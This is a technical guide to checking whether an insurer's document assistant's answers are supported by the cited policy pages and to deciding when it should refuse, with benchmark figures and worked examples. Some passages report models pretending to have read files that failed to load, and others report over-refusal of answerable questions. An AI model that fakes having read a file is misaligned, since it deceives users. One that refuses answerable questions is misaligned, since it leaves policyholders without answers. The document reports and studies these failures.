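2. Rewrite that part so that it makes sense alone, using the question and up to two sentences on either side. "It" becomes "the report", and "there" becomes "the insured home".
3. Split the result into the smallest statements that still make sense alone.

The reply then becomes three claims:

- Under the current home booklet, a policyholder has 14 days to report water damage.
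- Under the current home booklet, a policyholder has to report water damage in writing.
- Under the current home booklet, a policyholder has more than 14 days to report water damage if the home was unoccupied.

Page 27 supports the first claim and page 28 supports the third, but the model invented the second. If the checker treats the 14-day rule and the writing requirement as one claim, it should fail the combined claim, but it may pass it. *VeriTrail* (2025) used a language model as the checker, and its error analysis found that some wrong passes happened because the checker overlooked part of a claim.

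*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) splits the answer at its citation marks with simple pattern matching, so each unit is the text the model attached to one set of citations. This needs no model call, but a unit can contain several facts.

The evidence that finer splitting improves checking is weak. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) split claims into their separate facts, usually two to four each, and passed a claim only if every fact passed. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while that of the paper's own best checker fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Cost and time rose by a factor of two to four. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with ten checkers, including GPT-5.2, and splitting changed their average scores by between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

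Other studies conflict on whether splitting a claim into smaller ones helps to verify it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each smaller claim comes with its own matching evidence, which would explain some of the disagreement. Splitting too finely can also remove context that a claim needs (*The Warrant Gap*, 2026).

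Rewriting pronouns did not raise average accuracy in either test, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in Tang and colleagues' test, depending on the dataset. They suspect that checkers infer what "it" refers to because the passage is about the same subject. They still think the step matters for search. In the insurer's example, searching for "it has to be in writing" would not find a better page.

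A reasonable compromise is to split the answer at its citation marks, replace each pronoun with what it refers to, and split a piece further only if it fails the check. The extra work is then limited to the failures, where the insurer needs to know which part was wrong.

### The exception on the next page

A checker given only page 27 would accept the claim that a policyholder has 14 days to report water damage, even though the claim omits the exception on page 28. The verdict therefore depends on which pages the checker is given. The table lists the verdicts a careful reader would reach.

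| Claim | With page 27 only | With pages 27 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| A policyholder has 14 days | Supported | Partly supported, because the exception is missing |
| A policyholder whose home was unoccupied has 14 days | Supported | Not supported |
| A policyholder has 14 days, or 30 if the home was unoccupied | Not supported | Supported |

Given only page 27, the checker passes a false claim and rejects the only complete one. Checking each page separately doesn't help, because neither page supports the complete claim by itself. The software should combine all the passages a claim cites before it runs the checker.

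Joining the cited passages doesn't help if the model cited only page 27. *The Warrant Gap* treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which hidden context defeats a claim that the quoted text supports. The paper's method does not solve this problem. *SoK* makes a similar point about formal proofs, where a claim can follow logically from its source and still mislead because readers infer more than the claim states.

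*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers a useful test: missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Whether the policyholder was living in the house matters, unlike the colour of her front door. If she said in her question that she had been away for three months, the rewritten claim must include that.

The checker also needs to be given the exception. The simplest way is to include the neighbouring pages and every retrieved passage from the same edition in its input. For exceptions further away, the insurer can build the index to record which clauses modify which.

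A checker can also compare an answer with the whole document. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built one that reads up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is enough for many booklets. They tested it on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after a language model had inserted invented material into half of the answers. The checker caught 55% of this material. A version limited to 8,000 tokens caught only 6%, because it cut off part of the document in 95% of cases. Reading more text added little time. Each check took about 11 milliseconds at 8,000 tokens and 63 at 24,000.

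This checker missed 45% of inserted errors, which is not very good, and on short documents it did slightly worse than an existing checker. The test also contained only added falsehoods, no omitted exceptions. To find omissions, the insurer could ask a language model whether anything on these pages limits or changes the claim.

A verdict of "partly supported" is useful because it points to a different repair than "unsupported" does. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, gives that verdict to claims with small overstatements, missing nuances or a shift in scope. A builder can't count on precise grading, though. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores for distinguishing full, partial and no support, and none was consistently the best.

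### Entailment models, purpose-built checkers and judges

Most support checkers are one of three kinds.

An entailment model takes two texts, here the passage and the claim, and estimates how likely the first is to imply the second, contradict it, or do neither. Such models are usually small and fast, but many were trained on pairs of short sentences, which are much shorter than a page of policy wording.

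A purpose-built checker is also fairly small, but its developers train it on longer documents and on the mistakes that language models make. To train MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write, for each fact, two sentences that supported it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and another that left one out and so no longer supported the claim. These near-identical pairs train the checker to detect a single missing detail. The training set had 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection.

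On a benchmark of 13,000 claims, the largest MiniCheck model reached 74.7% accuracy and GPT-4 reached 75.3%, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. Running MiniCheck on the whole benchmark cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

Newer models score higher. Si and colleagues tested checkers on a cleaned version of this benchmark with one dataset added, using a 100-point scale that weights supported and unsupported claims equally. A larger MiniCheck scored 80.7, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, and their own checker, FaithLens, scored 86.4. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens, which also outputs an explanation with each verdict. Si and colleagues used the cleaned version because earlier work had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled, so gaps of a point or two between checkers mean little.

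A judge is a general language model with a written instruction, such as "rate from 0 to 1 how fully the passage supports this claim". It needs no training and can handle unusual wording, but it may be too lenient. In *CITECHECK*, GPT-4o correctly classified 97.0% of the supported statements in the development set but only 70.4% of the unsupported ones. DeepSeek-v3 correctly classified 99.2% of the supported statements and 39.6% of the unsupported ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 91.6% and 91.2% after training on the dataset. Llama had the advantage of training on output from the same system that produced the development set, and both judges are now old. Still, an insurer that has a few thousand labelled examples from its own assistant should probably try training a small checker.

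None of these checkers shows that the model took the claim from the page. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from general knowledge.

### Comparing checkers with AUROC

Support checkers usually return a score, and researchers compare checkers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

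Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each supported claim with each unsupported one gives four pairs. The supported claim scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, audited eight automatic scorers against human labels. The scorers were word overlap, three scores based on similarity of meaning (one blended with word overlap), two entailment models, MiniCheck and BERTScore. BERTScore finds the closest match in the passage for each word of the claim and averages the similarities. The table shows three of the eight, plus a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which Ding and colleagues tested separately on smaller samples.

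| Test set | Average length of evidence | Entailment model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where MiniCheck scored 0.85. Long answers alone don't explain the drop, because the same model came first, with 0.80, on another set of long answers with much shorter evidence. Long evidence is a plausible explanation, but doubling the amount of text the model could process did not help, and Ding and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. The other entailment model scored 0.72 on LFQA, so not every entailment model fails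 there.

BERTScore's win on LFQA is not a good reason for an insurer to use it. On a set of short, edited factual claims, it scored 0.60, while MiniCheck and the entailment model in the table both scored 0.81. That set tests the kind of error an assistant makes when it answers "21 days" instead of "14 days".

Past averages were a poor guide to which scorer would do best on a new set. Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three sets and tested it on the fourth, where it fell an average of 0.172 short of the best scorer. Using MiniCheck on every set fell short by only 0.044. MiniCheck is therefore a sensible starting point, but the insurer should label a sample of its own claims and test a few checkers on them.

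The judge's performance didn't collapse as the entailment model's did, and it did far better than anything else on ExpertQA. But it cost roughly 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its score for the same claim can change between runs. It returned no usable score for 72 of 480 claims. Counting those as 0.5 lowered its results by only two or three points, but a product still needs a rule for claims without a usable score. The test also cut the evidence to 1,500 characters, around 250 words, so on LFQA the judge often can't have received all of it.

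Using two judges doesn't solve the problem. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 of the claims, their agreement was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Where to set the threshold

AUROC measures how well a checker ranks claims, but a product needs a way to select which ones to stop. It flags every claim that scores below a threshold.

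Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. At the insurer's threshold, the checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the checker's 135 flags, about 30%, are right, even though it sounds accurate. Supported claims are so much more common than unsupported ones that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the real errors. Policyholders still benefit, because the share of unsupported claims they see falls from 5% to 1.2%.

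The chance of a false flag grows with the number of claims in an answer. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in an answer with five supported claims is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A product that withholds the whole answer after a single flag would therefore withhold about two in five such answers.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The first and last rows here are invented, like the example itself.

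| Setting | Bad claims caught | Good claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 60%, wrongly flags 2%) | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 of 951 |
| Middle (80%, 10%) | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 |
| Strict (90%, 20%) | 45 | 190 | 19% | 5 of 765 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one catches ten more bad claims and flags 76 more good ones, or about eight good claims for each bad one. Going from the middle setting to the strict one flags 19 more good claims for each additional bad one it catches. The strict setting probably flags too many good claims if the product deletes every flagged claim, but it can make good sense if a judge takes a second look at them.

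Suppose a check by the small checker takes one unit of compute and a check by the judge takes 100. Sending all 1,000 claims to the judge takes 100,000 units. Running the small checker at the strict setting and sending only its 235 flags to the judge takes 24,500, about a quarter as much. The judge can then release many of the 190 good claims that were flagged. The five bad claims that the small checker passed never reach the judge, so the first threshold should be strict.

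The builder may have less choice than these tables suggest. Tang and colleagues note that most checkers return scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have almost no effect. Training matters too. When Liu and colleagues weighted training towards catching rare errors, their checker flagged far too many supported words. Training data made up almost entirely of bad answers had a similar effect.

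The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many claims are bad. At the 9% found in *CITECHECK*, the middle setting would raise 163 flags, of which 72 (44%) would be correct. As the assistant improves and makes fewer bad claims, a larger share of the flags will be false, so the insurer should revisit the threshold.

### What to do with a claim that fails

The product can drop the claim, find another page for it, rewrite the answer or refuse.

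| Choice | When it fits | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | No passage supports it, and the rest of the answer stands without it | Almost none |
| Find another page | The claim is right but cites the wrong passage | From 0.014 to 1.6 seconds per claim, plus a new check |
| Rewrite | The claim is partly right, or the answer no longer reads properly | At least one more model call, often several seconds, plus a new check |
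| Refuse | The claim that answers the question fails and no repair works | Almost none, beyond any repair already tried |

When the cited page doesn't support a claim, the assistant should usually look for another page that does before deleting the claim. Maheshwari and colleagues, who work at Amazon, audited the answers of four language models in a document-search product. Between 67% and 91% of the facts that the cited page could not confirm were in another retrieved document. In those cases only the citation was wrong, so deleting the claim would have removed a correct fact.

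CiteFix scores every retrieved document against the claim and cites the best matches, keeping the number of citations the same. Maheshwari and colleagues compared several ways of scoring. The delays are 90th percentiles, meaning that nine in ten claims took no longer.

| How CiteFix scores the match | Relative change in facts correctly cited | Delay per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
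| Shared words plus the original search score | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| BERTScore | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
| BERTScore with extra training on the product's documents | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| A language model picks the document | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

The test had only 50 questions, so the top three methods are effectively tied. The simplest ones need almost no compute and can check each claim while the model writes the next.

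CiteFix can also make citations worse. One of the four models was already good at citing, and the method that combines shared words with the search score made its citations less accurate. The insurer should therefore replace only the citations that have failed a check. CiteFix always picks a citation, even for an invented fact, so the new citation has to go through the same checks as the old one.

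When a citation fails the check, the search for a better page must stay within the edition that governs the policy. If the assistant wrongly answers "21 days" and cites page 27, the check correctly fails. But a search that includes the older edition will find a page that supports "21 days", and citing that page would hide the error.

Deleting a claim is quick, but it can change the meaning of the remaining text. If the checker wrongly flags the sentence about unoccupied homes and the product deletes it, the policyholder sees only the 14-day rule. Exceptions and conditions should stay with the rule they modify, and if one of them fails the check, the product should rewrite or withhold the whole group.

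A later test of pruning was discouraging. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, filtered out weak passages before the model wrote its answer and removed unsupported citations afterwards. The share of claims that the cited documents supported rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant over 47 questions. The score for how well the answers addressed the questions fell from 0.531 to 0.476, partly because the system refused to answer more often, which lowers this score even when refusing is right.

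Rewriting is slower and more thorough. In *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model discards every statement that its cited passages don't support. Separately, the language model selects the useful retrieved passages and answers the question from each one alone. The entailment model checks the statements in these answers too, and the software adds the passage number to each statement that passes. The language model then merges the surviving statements from both sets into one answer.

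With Llama3-8B on one set of ambiguous questions, the entailment checks raised VeriCite's citation score from 68.9 to 77.7 out of 100, while the correctness of the answers stayed at 41.6. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, because the usual citation score also relies on an entailment model, so it favours answers that such a model has already filtered.

The citation score also depended on which model did the checking. On 200 questions, it was 80.1 with the entailment model, 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own statements. This suggests that a small model is a poor checker of its own answers.

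Filtering made answers to how and why questions less complete for all five models that Qian and colleagues tested. For Llama3-8B, the share of expected points in the answer fell from 12.8% with a plain prompt to 10.6% with VeriCite.

With five retrieved passages, VeriCite can need 12 calls to the language model: one for the draft, five to judge the passages, up to five to answer from them and one to merge the results. Many can run at the same time, but the policyholder waits for at least three rounds instead of one, and the product can't show any text until the last round begins. An insurer could save most of this time by rewriting only the answers that fail a check. The final merge relies on an instruction not to change the meaning of the statements, so the product should check the merged answer again.

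A much smaller rewrite is enough to fix the missing exception. The software sends the model the claim, pages 27 and 28, and the checker's objection, and asks for one corrected sentence that cites both pages.

The assistant refuses only when the central claim fails the check and one attempt to repair it also fails. Further attempts would make the policyholder wait longer and increase the chance that the checker passes a bad claim. At the middle setting, the checker passes a bad claim 20% of the time. If the model wrote three different bad versions and the checker's errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 49%.

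## Deciding when the assistant should refuse

A support check runs after the model has written an answer, but the insurer can often find out sooner that the booklet contains nothing about earthquakes. The insurer also needs to know why a question has no plain answer, because a refusal is not always the most useful reply.

### Questions that should not get a plain answer

| Problem | Example | Useful reply |
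|---|---|---|
| Off the product's subject | "Can you help with my tax return?" | Refuse, and mention what the assistant covers |
| On the subject but absent from the documents | "Am I covered for earthquakes?" | Refuse |
| Ambiguous | "How long do I have?" | Ask whether she means to report damage, to pay or to cancel |
| False premise | "Why does my excess double after a second claim?", when the booklet sets one excess for every claim | Correct the premise and cite the page |
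| Contradiction between documents | "How long do I have to report water damage?", when the index holds both editions and nothing shows which one governs | Give both limits with their pages, or ask which edition she has |
| Too fine-grained | "What is the limit for my laptop?", when the booklet gives only a limit for all contents | Give the general limit, and add that the booklet has no separate one for laptops |
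| File failed to load | "What does the repair estimate I uploaded come to?", when the upload arrived empty | Report the failure and ask for the file again |

The assistant should refuse outright only when a question is off the subject or the documents don't contain the answer. *RefusalBench*, the test by Muhamed and colleagues, also includes requests for opinions or predictions, such as whether the policy is good value.

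Some questions are only partly answerable. If the policyholder asks whether she is covered for burst pipes and earthquakes, and the documents address only one of them, it would be wrong to answer the whole question or to refuse all of it. The assistant should split the question and decide on each part separately. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of such questions, points out that earlier tests give one score per question and so can't detect whether an assistant handled each part correctly.

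An assistant can mistake a fact missing from its documents for a false premise in the question. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave models pages from a wiki about the video game Minecraft as they stood at the end of March 2025, then asked about features documented later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 31B properly refused, replying that the pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points, when it actually gives 4.

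An insurer's assistant could make the same mistake about a legal-expenses option that went on sale last week. The assistant should correct a premise only if a document contradicts it. If the documents don't mention the option, the assistant can say so but shouldn't conclude that the option doesn't exist.

When a file fails to load, a model may answer as though it had read it. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and asked its models the questions anyway. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. With a broken browsing tool, the rates were 61% and 11%.

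OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing content or disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. Its improvement over o3 was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline. gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for o3.

The insurer shouldn't rely on the model to catch failed files or searches, because ordinary code can detect an empty upload or an error from the search tool. These errors need their own message, separate from a refusal. If the search index is down and the assistant replies that the booklet gives no time limit for water damage, the policyholder has received a false refusal.

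### Passages that are close in topic but insufficient

Search scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, so a passage can score well without containing the answer. Suppose one page of the booklet reads, "Report water damage promptly. Your schedule gives the time limit." The page shares nearly every important word with the policyholder's question, so it will score very well, but it doesn't state the limit.

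Joren and colleagues call the retrieved passages sufficient if the information in them allows a plausible answer to the question. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can test sufficiency before the model writes anything, whereas a support check needs a claim to check.

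Their examples show how little information can be missing. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't reveal where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about his weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes clear that he lives in France.

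A passage can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong. A reader could answer "21 days" to the water-damage question from the older edition of the booklet, so that edition would pass a sufficiency test. The assistant therefore still needs the filter that keeps the wrong edition out of the search.

Joren and colleagues tested several automated ways to judge whether passages are sufficient to answer a question, using 115 deliberately hard pairs of questions and passages that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 93.0% of the pairs when its instructions included one worked example, and on 87.0% without it. An entailment model was right on only 82.6%, even though it was given the correct answer to look for. FLAMe, a smaller judging model, was right on 87.8%. FLAMe reads long passages in pieces and accepts them all if any one piece is sufficient, so it can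 miss an answer that combines facts from two pieces.

In the same study, models answered correctly from insufficient passages between 35% and 62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was often right. In other cases the model supplied the missing information from general knowledge, or the judge had mislabelled the passages. Joren and colleagues conclude that refusing whenever the judge finds the passages insufficient would lose too many correct answers. That matters less to the insurer, which wants a refusal when its documents don't support the answer, but the judge's errors remain a problem.

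### How sure the assistant has to be

No signal is certain, so the insurer has to decide how likely an answer must be to be right before the assistant gives it. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and a refusal scores 0. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering is worth on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is more than the zero for refusing when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so the assistant should answer if

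*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

| Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

With *c* = 4, an answer with a 75% chance of being right is worth 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the assistant should refuse. At 90%, it is worth 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the assistant should answer. The first row shows why ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal, answering can only raise the expected score.

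Scoring a refusal as zero is generous if the policyholder then has to wait on a helpline. If a refusal scores −*r* instead, the threshold falls to (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*), which is 0.7 when *c* = 4 and *r* = 0.5.

A document assistant's answer should count as right only if it is true and the documents support it. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied this standard in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, which compares three commercial products using *c* = 4. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product and asked 1,000 questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so any answer to these counted as wrong, even if it was true.

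| Product | Plain accuracy | Answered despite no answer in the documents | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 4 | Score at *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini ranked first on plain accuracy, partly because it answered almost every question. Of its 53 answers to the questions without support, 33 were true, so they would have counted as correct on an accuracy test.

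The study has weaknesses. CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, and 18 questions are too few to separate its product from OpenAI's, which answered just one more. The Gemini and OpenAI products had instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while CustomGPT.ai's had no such instructions. Still, the gap between Gemini and the other two is much too large to be due to chance.

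The rule also requires a reliable value of *p*, which a model's stated confidence does not provide. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, more than 73% of the replies gave the highest possible level, although accuracy was 40% to 69%.

Joren and colleagues got a better estimate by combining the model's confidence with the sufficiency judge's verdict in a simple statistical model. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The verdict didn't help Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, where the model was usually wrong anyway.

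The insurer should check whichever score it uses against a sample of its own questions. In this invented example, people have labelled 750 answers, and *c* is 4.

| Score | Questions | Right and supported | Value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 400 | 384 (96%) | 384 − 4 × 16 = 320 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 170 − 4 × 30 = 50 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 − 4 × 30 = −50 |
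| Below 0.5 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 − 4 × 30 = −100 |

The insurer should set the cut-off at 0.7. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, as long as answers with higher scores are more likely to be right.

### Where to make the decision

The software can decide to refuse at five points between the question and the finished answer.

| Where | What it has to go on | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
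|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, before the search | The question | Questions off the subject | Questions on the subject that the documents don't cover |
| Cut-off on search scores | How well the best passages match | Questions that resemble nothing in the documents | Passages that are close but insufficient |
| Sufficiency judge | The question and the passages | Missing facts | Outdated passages that do contain an answer |
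| Answering model | The question, the passages and its instructions | In principle, any of the problems | Often answers anyway |
| Support check | The answer and the cited passages | Claims the passages don't support | Wrongful refusals |

A topic classifier is a small model that sorts questions into "home insurance" and "other". It is fast and can reject a question without a search, but the earthquake question gets past it because it is about home insurance. It can also turn away real customers, because a message like "The bath upstairs has come through the kitchen ceiling" contains no insurance words.

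The early steps should therefore be lenient. Later steps can still stop an off-topic question that the classifier lets through, but they can't recover a valid question that it rejects.

Refusing when search scores fall below a cut-off takes almost no computing, but the scores-only detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tested missed most of the unanswerable questions. Word-matching scores also tend to rise with the length of the question, so a single cut-off may be too strict for short questions and too lenient for long ones.

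The CustomGPT.ai product shows the drawbacks a rule of this kind can have. It refused 289 times on questions that the documents did answer, about 10% of its attempts at them, and 258 of those refusals had no citations. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, this means that the search found nothing and the product declined, but a refusal may lack citations simply because it makes no claims that need a source. Of the product's wrong answers to such questions, 98% came with sources, so a rule that refuses only when the search finds nothing would have allowed nearly all of them.

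A sufficiency judge looks for the missing fact directly. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues for running this check before the model answers, partly because the alternatives do badly on material the model has not seen before. The paper used NeoQA, a set of questions about fabricated news, so a model can find the answers only in the supplied passages. Four methods that read a finished answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at ranking a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one, where guessing scores 0.5.

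The judge adds a delay to every question, so according to the same paper, it should take much less time than writing an answer. The fairly small models tested in the paper took a median of 150 to 855 milliseconds to write up to 24 tokens, and a large model as judge could easily take longer. A judge would also wrongly reject about 60 of every 900 answerable questions if it had the error rate that Joren and colleagues found for Gemini.

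When the judge rejects the passages, the system can search again. Another search can find an answer on a page that the first one missed, but it also gives the model more passages that could lead it to a wrong answer. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, models that rated the passages insufficient could request up to two more rounds of search. Correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

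One model, GPT-OSS 120B, correctly refused a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search. After searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing more passages from the effect of deciding again whether to answer. Still, one extra search seems enough for an insurer, and the judge should examine the new passages as strictly as the first.

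The support check comes last and catches unsupported claims that the other steps let through. It can't detect a wrongful refusal, because a refusal contains no claim about the policy to check. If the sufficiency judge accepted the passages and the model refused anyway, the software can prompt the model once more.

An insurer that already instructs its model to refuse and afterwards checks whether the passages support its answers should add the sufficiency judge next. A topic classifier is the easiest step to leave out, since passages from a home-insurance booklet will also be insufficient to answer a question about tax returns.

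### Leaving the decision to the answering model

The simplest design lets the answering model decide when to refuse. *RefusalBench* tests this by introducing defects into questions that models could previously answer. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions paired with a single source document and 100 paired with ten passages. They applied 176 kinds of change to the questions or the passages, covering six types of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction.

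Each defect has three intensities. At low intensity, the question is still answerable, and the model should answer it. At medium intensity, the defect makes refusal necessary, and at high intensity it is severe, often a logical paradox. In the booklet, a low-intensity contradiction might be "14 days" on one page and "two weeks" on another, while a medium-intensity one might be "14 days" and "21 days". The low setting is included to identify models that refuse too readily.

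Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. With ten passages, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right type of defect, so these figures understate how often the models refused when they should have. This is clearest for GPT-4o, which rarely answered when it should have refused but named the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused most of the answerable questions.

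The reason for a refusal matters to the policyholder. Models tended to report missing information whatever the defect was, and they hardly ever recognised a question that asked for too fine a level of detail. An assistant that does this would refuse "How long do I have?" when it should ask what she means. *HopRefusalBench*, a test of ten models from 2026, also separates refusals that identify the actual gap from generic ones and from those that give a wrong reason.

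Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens before it replied changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, but models also did poorly in a newer test. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 983 test cases built from the search logs of working company systems, in fields that include law, medicine and finance. In 227 cases, the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, refusing 42.7% of these, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6%. In another 309 cases, the passages contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 did best, recognising 44.3% of the contradictions, while GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%.

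Each case also included several instructions about format, tone and the use of sources, which may have distracted the models. The study does not report a rate of false refusals to compare with these figures.

Some of the test cases included explicit rules for handling gaps and conflicts. With these rules, all 13 models recognised significantly more contradictions, but only two refused significantly more of the unanswerable questions. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because contradictions are visible in the passages, while refusing requires the model to detect that something is missing. They didn't assign the rules at random, so the cases with rules may have differed in other ways.

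*When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a study by Setiawan that seems to find the opposite. Instructing small models to refuse worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The results may be compatible, because a misleading passage can point to one wrong answer with nothing to contradict it. The insufficient passages in *EnterpriseRAG* were close to the topic, and some were probably misleading in this way.

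*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) examines false refusals more closely. Its 114 questions concern fictional people and events, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. No model got more than 90% right overall. Qwen3-235B-Thinking wrongly refused 12.0% of the answerable questions, which *LIT-RAGBench* counts as moderate. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more prone to false refusals, perhaps because it refuses when the reasoning gets hard, and the Claude models were the most prone. The set is small, but it suggests that a model that refuses readily can't always tell which questions are answerable.

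An insurer also can't assume that its next model will refuse correctly more often. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models and found no significant link between correct refusals and either release date or size, although larger models answered more accurately. Twenty of the models had downloadable weights, so the result may be weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

Their results also complicate the earlier finding that documents make models less likely to refuse. A single search raised correct refusals from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the increase was significant in 38 of 40 setups. One difference between the tests is how often the models refused without documents. Gemini refused every question in the test by Joren and colleagues, so its rate could only fall, while the Minecraft models rarely refused. A passage that lists every other kind of horse armour may also make the missing one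 easier to notice.

### Training a model to refuse

If a model answers questions it should refuse, its builder can train it on questions whose correct reply is "I don't know". This reliably increases refusals, but the model may also refuse questions it should answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had trained to refuse. It correctly refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained this way also refused more of the unanswerable questions and attempted fewer of the answerable ones. When Joren and colleagues tried such training, their models still gave wrong answers more often than they refused.

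In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) report a better balance. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to answer questions at banks, where the trained model is now in use. Some training examples paired a real customer question with passages that were on topic but didn't contain enough information to answer it, and gave "I don't know" as the correct reply. They varied the share of these examples from 10% to 30% and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions it could have answered.

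The 22% doesn't match the paper's counts, which show 17,795 refusal examples out of 98,648, or 18.0%. The figure is probably the ratio of refusals to the other 80,853 examples, which is 22.0%. The training had two stages, and all the refusal examples came in the second, where they made up 46.5% of the data.

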